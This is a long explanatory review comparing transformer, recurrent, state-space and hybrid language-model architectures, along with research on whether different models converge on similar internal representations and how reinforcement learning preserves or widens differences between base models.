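Suppose, for illustration, that Mamba's fixed-size memory holds eight four-bit numbers, or 32 bits in all. It has 2^32 possible states, but there are 2^40 different strings of 40 bits, so on average 256 strings share each state. The network can't distinguish strings that share a state, so any output is correct for at most one of them. If the string is random, the network's chance of copying it correctly is at most 1 in 256. For a random string of n bits and a memory of M bits, where n is larger than M, the chance is at most 2^(M−n), however the network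 is trained.

In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that any model with a fixed-size memory is limited in how long a string it can copy, while a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length. The transformer can do this by searching the earlier text for the last few tokens it wrote and then writing whatever came next there. When they tested released language models, the transformers were far better than the state-space models at copying and at retrieving information from a passage.

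The memories of real models are much bigger than 32 bits. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer used in several recent models. One layer's memory holds 552,960 16-bit numbers, or about 8.8 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits, so the layer could hold at most about 520,000 random tokens. A standard attention layer in the same model uses 485 times as much memory for a passage of 32,000 tokens.

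In practice, a recurrent network runs into difficulty well before the length of a long novel, which this count suggests it could handle, partly because of how it stores items. Each of the layer's 30 heads (parts that work in parallel) stores an item as a value under a key, a list of 96 numbers that works as a label. Two items stay fully separate only if their keys are at right angles, and a 96-dimensional space has only 96 directions that are all at right angles to each other. After that, every new item interferes with some of the old ones. Even if all the heads stored different items, the layer could keep only 2,880 of them without interference.

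A recurrent network may also not learn to use its memory well. Merrill and colleagues trained small models to predict the result of code that lists some bits and then looks up one of them, such as the 36th. The transformer was nearly perfect. The recurrent network was right 83% of the time with 64 bits and 68% with 128, where guessing would give 50%. Eight 16-bit numbers would be enough to store 128 bits, so the network can't have been near its theoretical storage limit.

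The same weakness seems to appear in full-size models. Merrill and colleagues compared Falcon Mamba, a pure state-space model, with Olmo 3, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. Both have about 7 billion parameters and were trained on about 6 trillion tokens. On multiple-choice science questions, Falcon Mamba scored 64.2 and Olmo 3 scored 66.2. On RULER, which mostly tests whether a model can find and combine details in a long text, Falcon Mamba fell from 68.2 at 4,000 tokens to 4.7 at 32,000, while Olmo 3 fell from 94.9 to 78.3. The two models had different training data, and Falcon Mamba was also well behind in mathematics and programming, so architecture can't explain every gap. But Falcon Mamba's steep drop on longer texts is what one would expect from its fixed-size memory.

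If a recurrent network has the same average loss as a transformer but is worse at predicting tokens that depend on recall, it must be better at predicting some others.

### What a model can compute in one pass

Transformers have their own weakness, which is keeping track of something that changes many times. If a ball is under one of five cups and the cups are swapped many times, working out where the ball ends up requires applying the swaps in order. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps before it predicts the next token, however many swaps there are.

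In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who both later worked on Olmo Hybrid, proved that a transformer with limited arithmetic precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single pass. These are roughly the problems that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the input is. Tracking swaps among five objects is one of the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, where the number of steps can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most experts believe that NC¹ contains problems outside TC⁰, though nobody had proved it when Olmo Hybrid came out. If they are right, no such transformer can track an arbitrarily long list of swaps in one pass. Following a chess game from some kinds of move list is equally hard.

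A recurrent network would seem to be ideal for this, since it updates its memory one token at a time. Yet Mamba has the same limit as the transformer. Its update rescales each number in the memory separately, so it can't move the contents of one place to another. Gated DeltaNet can mix them. Ignoring some details, its update multiplies the memory by I − c·kkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is the current key and c is a number. If k = (1, −1)/√2 and the memory holds the numbers a and b, then

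- with c = 1, both numbers become (a + b)/2, and the difference between them is lost
- with c = 2, a and b change places.

The usual version of Gated DeltaNet keeps c below 1. Merrill and colleagues let c go up to 2, which makes swaps possible, and trained small models on code that repeatedly swaps variables. With c allowed up to 2, the recurrent network was nearly perfect at every length they tried, while the transformer got worse quickly as length increased. With c kept below 1, the recurrent network was right 22% of the time after 128 swaps, and guessing would give 20%.

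Merrill and colleagues also combined the two kinds of task. The code first swaps some pointers and then uses one of them to look up a bit in a long list. They proved that neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can do this at every length, given the same assumption about TC⁰, but that a hybrid with both kinds of layer can. In the experiment, only the hybrid stayed close to perfect. It too needed the larger range of c, and its accuracy on the longest lists fell to 57% without it.

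These large differences in ability follow from the structure of the networks. But a theorem about arbitrarily long inputs doesn't rule out success on the lengths people care about, because a deep transformer could handle many swaps. The theorem also concerns what some setting of the parameters could compute, which training may not find.

It's also unclear how much this matters for ordinary text. The range of c determined whether a model could track swaps, but changing it made no visible difference to average loss on a set of standard tasks. With about a billion parameters, the hybrid with the larger range had a loss of 0.669 bits per byte of text, and the one with the smaller range had 0.667.

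### Could a limit on computation act as a compute multiplier?

Merrill and colleagues propose a theory of how such limits might still affect the loss. They assume that predicting text consists of many small tasks, some common and some rare, and that an architecture can express most of them but not all. The model has to approximate the rest with something like a big lookup table, which takes more examples to learn.

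Suppose one task in ten is of this kind and takes ten times as many examples, and that loss falls as the 0.22 power of the amount of data. The coefficient of the scaling law is then higher by a factor of 0.9 + 0.1 × 10^0.22, or about 1.07, so the model needs 1.07^(1/0.22) times as much data to reach the same loss, or about a third more. The exponent is the same, so the disadvantage is a constant multiplier, as in the first of the three patterns described earlier.

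Whether the gap in loss persists in the very long run depends on how good the lookup tables can get. If they eventually work as well as a real solution, the gap shrinks towards zero as models grow. If they never do, the weaker architecture has a higher irreducible loss and the gap is permanent. Merrill and colleagues found no clear difference in irreducible loss between their hybrids and transformers, which fits the first case better.

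The result on c doesn't fit the theory, however. Gated DeltaNet with the smaller range should be able to express fewer tasks, but it improved with scale just as well. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other advantage over attention, or that the version with the smaller range can express more than anyone has proved.

### Writing out the steps

The limits on transformers apply to one pass through the network, which produces one token. A model that writes out its reasoning makes another pass for every token, and each pass can use what the model has already written. In the game with the cups, it can write down the ball's position after each swap, so the next pass only has to work out one swap. With enough written steps, a transformer can in theory compute anything a computer can.

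The gain comes from writing down intermediate results, and extra passes alone aren't enough. Merrill and Sabharwal also studied transformers that get blank tokens instead of written steps. These models stay inside TC⁰ even with very many blanks.

Poor state tracking is therefore less of a barrier for a modern reasoning model than for one that must answer immediately, but the reasoning model has to write more to compensate. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that on some problems a hybrid needs to write less than a standard transformer. The paper's lower bounds, unlike the earlier result on swaps, don't depend on an unproved assumption about complexity classes.

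A recurrent network doesn't get the same help with recall. Once it has finished reading a document, its output depends on the document only through its memory. If two documents leave the memory in the same state, the network can't distinguish them, however much it reasons afterwards. It would have to read the document again, which it can do if it runs as an agent that can reopen files. But its memory would need to retain enough information to detect that something was missing.

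### Storing facts and working things out

Some other designs change the balance between remembering facts and reasoning. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi et al., 2024) compared mixtures of experts with ordinary transformers. Adding experts without increasing the computation per token kept improving the models' memorization, but their reasoning stopped improving. A fact can be stored in a single expert that runs only when the fact is needed, so memory depends on the total number of parameters. A step of reasoning can use only the parameters that are active for that token, so adding inactive ones doesn't help. The paper also proves that a slightly wider ordinary transformer can solve some graph problems that no number of narrow experts can.

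So two models could have the same loss because one has stored more facts and the other is better at reasoning. But mixtures of experts can also gain in reasoning. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax, describes a test in which the company replaced 32 experts with 128 smaller ones and used eight per token instead of two. The total and active parameter counts stayed the same, so the model could store no more than before, but it had many more ways to combine its experts. Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 19.6 to 24.1, while its score on MMLU rose only from 39.8 to 40.2.

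Looped transformers have the opposite bias. They run the same few layers several times, so they take many steps but have few parameters to store facts in. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi and colleagues (2025) found that these models had a higher loss than ordinary transformers of the same depth and were worse at recalling facts, but did comparatively well on reasoning tasks such as math word problems. A looped model therefore reasons better than an ordinary model of equal loss. In an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, models that gained layers during training also had a different relation between loss and accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues cite that paper and accept that their own line may hold only for conventional training and the standard designs they tried.

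### Hybrids

Since attention is good at recall and some recurrent layers are good at tracking changes, it makes sense to combine them. Most of the large hybrids of 2025 and 2026 have about three recurrent layers for every attention layer. The recurrent layers also make long texts cheaper to process, which is probably the main reason companies use them.

Olmo Hybrid is the most useful of these models for comparing architectures, because the Allen Institute for AI trained it with the same data and most of the same training recipe as Olmo 3. Both have about 7 billion parameters. In Olmo 3, three-quarters of the layers use sliding-window attention, which covers only the most recent few thousand tokens, and the rest use full attention. Olmo Hybrid replaces the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers.

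Merrill and colleagues report that Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. Olmo Hybrid therefore matched Olmo 3 on MMLU while its loss was still higher, which would not happen if both models were on the same loss-to-loss curve. This is evidence against a single curve, from models about 17 times as large as the ones Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained. But it comes from only one pair of training runs, and benchmark scores are noisier than losses.

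The rest of the profile changed during training. After pretraining, the hybrid was ahead in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but behind in programming (17.1 against 19.6), which is somewhat at odds with its theoretical advantage in following code. After a further stage of training on selected data, it was slightly ahead in programming too (32.9 against 32.1).

On RULER at 64,000 tokens, Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. Part of this gap comes from the models' different methods of handling token positions in long texts. When both used Olmo 3's method, the hybrid scored 76.9, so replacing the layers accounts for about six of the 14 points.

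The hybrid did less well after it learned to write long chains of reasoning. It still led on MMLU, 80.5 to 74.9, but trailed on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, 55.2 to 57.6. Greater expressive power evidently doesn't guarantee better reasoning. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training data held the hybrid back, because it had been chosen with Olmo 3 in mind. They also had trouble with rounding errors, which can build up in a recurrent memory over thousands of tokens.

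*Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a more one-sided result. It compares a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, to a full-attention model trained with the same recipe. The hybrid reportedly won by a sizeable margin on every task evaluated, including long texts and reinforcement learning. It also needed up to 75% less memory for past tokens, about what one would expect from replacing three-quarters of the attention layers. The comparison is fair in form, but Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, was testing its own invention.

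The largest of the three is Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, with 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active. According to Qwen's model card, its 60 layers form 15 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer. Its release shows that a hybrid can work at this size, but without a comparable full-attention model, we can't tell what the recurrent layers contributed. As Merrill and colleagues point out, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear lack the larger range of c, so the proof about tracking swaps doesn't apply to the two largest of these hybrids.

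Some hybrids have no full attention and combine recurrent layers with sliding windows. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) points out the advantage that their memory doesn't grow with the text. The counting argument therefore applies to the whole model, which can't copy an arbitrarily long document however well its parts work together.

### MiniMax's change of mind

MiniMax built one of the first very large hybrids, MiniMax-Text-01, and then went back to full attention for its next main series, M2. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains the decision.

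MiniMax-Text-01 combined full attention with a recurrent design called Lightning Attention. It looked as good as full attention on MMLU, MATH and the other standard benchmarks of the time, as smaller hybrids had. At a larger scale, the company found that the hybrid was clearly worse at complex reasoning that links several pieces of information. Its researchers made new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But they didn't know whether the tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses. Sun also mentions practical problems, such as sensitivity to rounding and immature software.

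MiniMax's later report on M2 tells the same story, and neither account gives figures for the weakness in the Lightning hybrid. The report does give figures for a second type of hybrid, in which some of M2's attention layers became sliding windows:

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
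| RULER, finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translating a rare language into English from material in the prompt | 60.0 | 45.0 |

The two models looked the same on MMLU and MATH. After post-training, the differences on agent tasks were mixed. The hybrid solved fewer software problems (50.2% against 54.7%) and did much worse on a customer-service test set in a telecoms company, but it did better on the retail version of that test.

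MiniMax made these hybrids by adding sliding windows to a partly trained model and continuing its pretraining. Sun says that the attention patterns for retrieving information form early and that later training can hardly change them, so some of the deficit may come from the conversion. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from another developer, describes a sliding-window hybrid that matched or beat full attention once each head could learn to pay little or no attention to any token in its window. The M2 report mentions trying something similar without success, and Sun denies that this was the problem. The models also differed in data, window size and training history, so it's hard to say what made the difference.

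In June 2026, MiniMax moved away from full attention again, this time to sparse attention. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) describes a layer that keeps a record of every token but doesn't read them all. A small component scores the earlier text in blocks of 128 tokens, and each group of heads reads only the 16 highest-scoring blocks. The model can still miss information if it picks the wrong blocks, but that information remains available. By contrast, most layers in the Lightning hybrid compressed the earlier text, and a sliding window discards whatever is outside it.

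In a test on models with 109 billion parameters, each trained on 3 trillion tokens, the loss curves of a sparse-attention model and a full-attention model were almost indistinguishable. Their scores were within a few points on most text benchmarks, but the sparse model was 13 points ahead on one test of understanding web pages and eight points ahead on one video test. Each design was trained only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

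Lai and colleagues also converted a second model from full attention to sparse attention late in pretraining. It scored 72.1 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, and the full-attention model scored 72.0. The sparse model was about two points behind on document retrieval and ranking tasks, and Lai and colleagues list the remaining gap in long-text retrieval as an unsolved problem. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MiniMax nevertheless used the design in 57 of the 60 layers of MiniMax-M3, which has about 428 billion parameters. The same survey describes a newer Qwen model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has one sparse attention layer after every three layers of Gated DeltaNet.

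## Do differently built models form similar internal representations?

Two models with different designs could reach the same benchmark score through different internal computations, and might then perform very differently on problems that no benchmark covers. Researchers have therefore compared activations, the numbers a network computes in its layers as it processes an input. More capable models tend to place the same inputs next to each other, even when their architectures and training data differ. It is unsettled whether their overall arrangement of inputs also converges, and some of the similarity comes from shared architecture or from how researchers measure it.

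### How to compare activations

At each layer, a network turns an input into a list of numbers, which is the model's representation of that input. Measures of representational alignment check whether two inputs that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. Comparing the lists number by number doesn't work because one model may use 2,048 numbers and another 4,096, and even lists of equal length can use different coordinates, like two maps of a city with north in different directions.

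For nearest-neighbour overlap, researchers take n inputs and find the k inputs closest to each one in both models. Then

overlap = average over i of |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

where S_A(i) is the set of input i's k nearest neighbours in model A, and the bars count the inputs that are in both sets. The result runs from 0 to 1, and two unrelated models average k/(n − 1).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs, including those that are far apart. It starts by subtracting the model's average representation from each one. K_ij is then the dot product of model A's representations of inputs i and j (multiply matching numbers and add up the results), and L_ij is the same for model B. Summing over all i and j,

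CKA = Σ K_ij·L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij²)

This equals 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other.

Here are three invented models that represent each word with a single number:

| Model | cat | dog | car | truck | rose | tulip | Overlap with A (k = 1) | CKA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −11 | −9 | −1 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −11 | −9 | 9 | 11 | 1 | 0.26 |
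| C | −11 | −1 | −9 | 1 | 9 | 11 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

In model B, every word has the same nearest neighbour as in model A, but the animals and vehicles have changed places. Multiplying each word's number in A by its number in B and adding the results gives 206, compared with 406 for A with itself, so the CKA is (206/406)², or 0.26. Model C only swaps "dog" and "car". That breaks two of the three pairs, but the other four words don't move, and the CKA is much higher. Two models can therefore have the same nearest neighbours but different overall arrangements, or similar overall arrangements but different nearest neighbours.

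### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. Images and text are like shadows of the same world, and the hypothesis is that models trained on either one learn to represent that world in much the same way.

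Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs, looking at which ten others were closest to each photograph in each model's representation. Models that did well on most of 19 test tasks had similar sets of neighbours, while the weaker models varied more. However, 49 of the 78 were versions of one small convolutional network trained on different sets of images, some of them synthetic, so the comparison tests training data more than architecture.

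Huh and colleagues then compared vision models, which processed 1,024 images from Wikipedia, with language models, which processed the captions. Language models that predicted text better had more neighbours in common with the vision models, and those with more in common also scored higher on tests of common sense and mathematics. The overlap reached only 16%, though this is about 16 times the chance level. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

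They suggest three causes of convergence:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves models with fewer options.
- If there is a best representation, larger models are more likely to be able to get close to it, whatever their architecture.
- Networks favour simple solutions, and larger ones may do so more strongly, so they tend to pick the same solution out of the many that fit the data.

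The second and third causes are weaker when architectures differ a lot. Making a model larger doesn't remove every limit of its design, such as a recurrent network's fixed-size memory. What counts as simple also depends on the design. For example, tracking a long series of swaps is easy for some recurrent layers but hard for a transformer.

Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world of separate events. A model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. With enough data, the dot product of its representations of a and b approaches

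log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If thunder and lightning occur together ten times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 2.3. This ratio is the same for pictures of the events as for words about them, so a vision model and a language model end up with the same dot products. The argument requires every observation to identify its event completely, and captions don't do that. In line with this, more detailed captions produced better alignment.

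*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if their two kinds of data show the same world and the training pairs for each relate the same states of that world. The paper suggests that the theorem explains why language models align only partly with vision models.

### Correcting for chance

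Huh and colleagues relied on neighbour overlap partly because CKA showed only a very weak trend in their early tests. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) finds a strong trend in raw CKA on the same image–caption data, but argues that most of it comes from model size.

Greater width and depth can both make models seem more similar than they are. Width is the length of the list of numbers a model uses to represent each input. In a very wide model, the lists for unrelated inputs are all nearly at right angles to one another, so two wide models can seem to arrange inputs the same way when they have learned nothing in common. Depth matters because researchers rarely know which layers correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs that could score high by coincidence, and two 48-layer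 models have 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairs, so that an image goes with some other image's caption. They then recompute the whole score, including the search for the best layers. Repeating this many times gives the range of scores that chance produces. They take the threshold τ that only about 5% of these scores exceed, and convert the real score s to

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

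A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models' representations matched in which inputs were nearby, but not in how far away those inputs were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Because some correlation with CKA remained, their result weakens the case for global convergence without ruling it out.

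Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest why neighbours would match when the overall arrangement doesn't. They assume that a representation is a sum of a few attributes, such as "animal" or "has wheels", and that models find the same attributes but weight them differently. Two inputs with many attributes in common will be close under almost any weights. How far a cat is from a truck depends on the weights, so it varies from model to model. In support, they found that splitting the activations into such attributes often made models align better.

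### Two disputes about the measurements

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October 2026 that the calibration itself may remove the global trend. For unrelated inputs, the expected CKA between two layers is

√(P_A·P_B) / (n − 1)

where P is a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which its representations vary. With 1,024 inputs, chance CKA is about 0.10 if both layers have an effective dimension of 100, and about 0.29 if both have 300.

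In a search over layers, the threshold depends on the pair with the highest chance score, which may not be the pair that matches best. Suppose the best-matching layers score 0.50 and the threshold is 0.10, so the calibrated score is 0.44. If the best-matching layers in a larger model also score 0.50, but other layers raise the threshold to 0.29, the calibrated score is only 0.30.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table shows the rank correlation between a model's size and its best CKA with vision models:

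| Family | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When the researchers chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. A version of CKA with a chance level of zero also kept its trend. The researchers conclude that whether representations converge globally remains an open question.

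That seems right, though their evidence for a global trend isn't strong either. Two of the families had only three sizes each, which is too few to rule out chance. The trends also depend on how researchers treat extreme activations. Huh and colleagues cap the largest values before comparing models. Without this step, the BLOOMZ trend at middle depth reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So the local result is less certain than it would appear from calibration alone.

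The second dispute is about the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) measured neighbour overlap on much larger collections of images and captions. In a small collection, both models may match a car with the only other car. In a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about a car of the same make and model in any pose. Overlap fell sharply as the collection grew, and Koepke et al. concluded that the models share broad categories but not fine detail. They also found that newer language models don't continue the trend towards better alignment with vision.

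Shi and colleagues reply that a larger collection of images makes the test stricter. With ten neighbours, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 on 256 images to 0.0085 on 16,384. But the chance level fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the overlap rose relative to chance, from about 2 times to about 14 times. The models therefore share some fine detail, but not much.

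Models with similar training keep far more of this overlap. Over the same range, it fell much more slowly between two vision models, and it hardly fell at all between two copies of a small language model trained from different random starts.

### Failed problems and untrained networks

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether models become alike because they get things right, which images and captions can't show. They used 800 questions about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They tested 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, then added two with 70 and 72 billion.

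Usama and Chang found that models' representations were more similar on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. The gap was about the same when they included the two largest models. If models converge by representing reality correctly, their alignment should be highest on the problems they solve. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways, but they proposed this after seeing the result.

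Untrained networks, which have an architecture and random parameters but have learned nothing, had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained models. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 against 0.435.

All of these models are transformers. Even with random parameters, a transformer passes much of its input forward from layer to layer, so questions with similar wording stay close together. Two such networks can therefore have similar activations before training, and training made them less alike in this experiment. A high CKA between two transformers may come from their shared architecture, so it doesn't show that architecture has stopped mattering.

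Neighbour overlap between untrained models isn't always so high. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) compared Qwen2, which reads text from left to right, with the part of FLAN-T5 that reads it in both directions. CKA fell from about 0.81 before training to 0.01 after, but neighbour overlap rose from about 0.05 to between 0.18 and 0.30. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the fall in CKA to a few very large activations in trained models, which can dominate the measure. This doesn't explain why Usama and Chang found the opposite for neighbour overlap. They used the activations at the last token of a whole problem, whereas Cárdenas Piepereit averaged over the tokens of short concepts, so the two experiments may not be comparable.

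Alignment also varied by stage of processing, and was much higher as the models processed questions than as they produced answers. Usama and Chang trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and divided each model at the first layer where the classifier did better than chance. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

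### Translating between models

Alignment scores are indirect evidence. A more practical test is to move information from one model to another and see whether it still works.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator between embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. The translator never receives both models' lists for the same text. It learns to produce lists that a second network can't distinguish from the target model's own, to preserve the distances between texts, and to recover the original list when translating there and back. This can only work if the two models' arrangements of texts already have similar shapes.

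For most pairs of models, over 90% of translated texts were closer to their true counterpart than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. This is strong evidence of shared structure, but the models did not differ much in design. All were built on transformers, and the three based on BERT, an older language model, matched almost perfectly without any translation.

Results were much worse on medical records. For one pair, the success rate fell from 84% on ordinary text to 1%. The average similarity between translated and true lists fell only from 0.83 to 0.82, so the translator probably still found the right region but couldn't separate one record from another. It had trained only on questions and answers from Wikipedia, which may partly explain the failure.

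Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared how activations affect output in different models. For each word, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a rotation between two models on some words and tested it on others. When they took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a Llama model trained only on text and added it to the activations of a model that processes images, the second model identified a dog in a photograph as an elephant. In pictures with two dogs, changing the activations for one half of the picture changed the answer for that half in 92% of tests.

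Across 23 language models, the arrangements of these directions had an average similarity (CKA) of 0.78 in late layers. The average fell to 0.57 when Murphy and Brostow replaced the inner layers with untrained ones and kept the trained output layer, so learning in the inner layers made the models more alike. Alignment grew with size up to about a billion parameters and levelled off. If that plateau is real, further scaling won't remove the remaining differences.

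The match was weaker for image classifiers that had never been trained on text. A direction from a language model had about 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and two-thirds of that effect also raised related categories.

Cárdenas Piepereit tried to move whole activation states from one model to another. A trained translator picked out the right question from 20 in 45–50% of cases when both models process text from left to right, but did no better than chance with FLAN-T5. A harder test inserted the translated activations into the second model while it generated text. Moving states from Qwen2 to Phi-3 shifted the text towards the right question in seven of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted state came from an unrelated question. The two pairs in which Mistral received the states had no successes in 30 trials each. Even successful transfers rarely gave a correct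 answer. For example, a question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about the number of legs on animals. The samples are small, but they show that a good match between activations may be of little use to the receiving model.

Few of these studies go outside the transformer family. *Towards Universality* (2024) compares a transformer with Mamba, the state-space model. It uses sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into separate features, each responding to something recognizable in the text, and matches these features between the two models. It also finds that Mamba's circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation, are built much like the transformer's, with some differences. This fits the two designs' similar results on short benchmark questions.

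### Why similar representations don't imply similar abilities

Two models can have similar internal representations and still give different answers. If their activations were identical in every layer but the last, where they used different rules to turn activations into words, their alignment in the earlier layers would be perfect, yet one could answer yes wherever the other answered no. Usama and Chang's models showed a somewhat similar pattern. Average alignment (CKA) was 0.951 for pairs of models that gave different answers and 0.906 for pairs that gave the same one.

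A model can also contain information that it doesn't use. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) argue on philosophical grounds that what an activation stands for depends on what the rest of the system does with it. An activation that responds to dogs may also respond to a horse in poor light, and finding the same activation in a second model doesn't settle what it stands for.

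Models with dissimilar representations can still have the same abilities. If a model multiplies its activations h by a matrix W to get its output, replacing h with 2h and W with W/2 leaves the output the same. Other changes to h that W can compensate for stretch some directions and shrink others, which alters the relative distances between the representations of different inputs. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear networks to reproduce their input. Without a penalty on large parameters, none of the 48 pairs of runs they compared at each finite sample size met their standard for agreement on neighbours or CKA, even though the networks had the same architecture and task. With the penalty, the runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples.

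Most alignment studies also use short, fairly ordinary inputs, such as captions, single words and brief questions. A recurrent network could represent a caption exactly as a transformer does and still lose a name from the first page of a long report. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and embedding models align less well on uncommon words. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation scales as one over the square root of the word's frequency, so a word that is 100 times rarer would have ten times as much noise. Huh and colleagues expect that systems built for a single purpose, such as predicting protein structures, might not converge with the rest. Studies of models of molecules and materials could test this.

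## Does later training erase or amplify differences in the starting model?

Applying the same reinforcement learning to different models usually preserves the differences between them and sometimes widens them, because the method mostly strengthens what a model already does. But some large gaps close after extra training on the right data, without any change to the architecture.

This allows a test much like the one on bacteria, in which biologists put populations with different pasts through the same further evolution. Here the starting populations are base models, which have been pretrained but not yet post-trained. Most of the experiments compare Alibaba Cloud's Qwen models with Meta's Llama models. Both are transformers of similar design, so the comparison is better evidence about the lasting effects of the training recipe than about architecture.

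### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

A program can check the answers to some questions, such as mathematics problems with a known result. The model writes several answers to each question, often 16, and the program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0. GRPO, a widely used method, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If four of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

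Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already sometimes does, so two models can learn very different amounts from the same questions. A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, while a model that solves it 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance. *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) expresses this in terms of length, and finds that the learning signal is strongest when the token limit is 1.5 to 2 times the average number of tokens the model needs to reach its first correct solution.

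### A gap that came from habits

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models with about 3 billion parameters each, given identical training in the number game Countdown. The player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

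Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked (gave up on an approach that wasn't working) far more often than Llama. It also set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters did these things more often than the small one, but it still rarely backtracked, so scale alone might not close the gap.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on examples of them written by another model. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama did as well as Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens didn't help, and left Llama at around 30–35%. Reinforcement learning did select the habits that were useful for the game, but only when Llama had already learned them. When the examples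 contained all four habits, it strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

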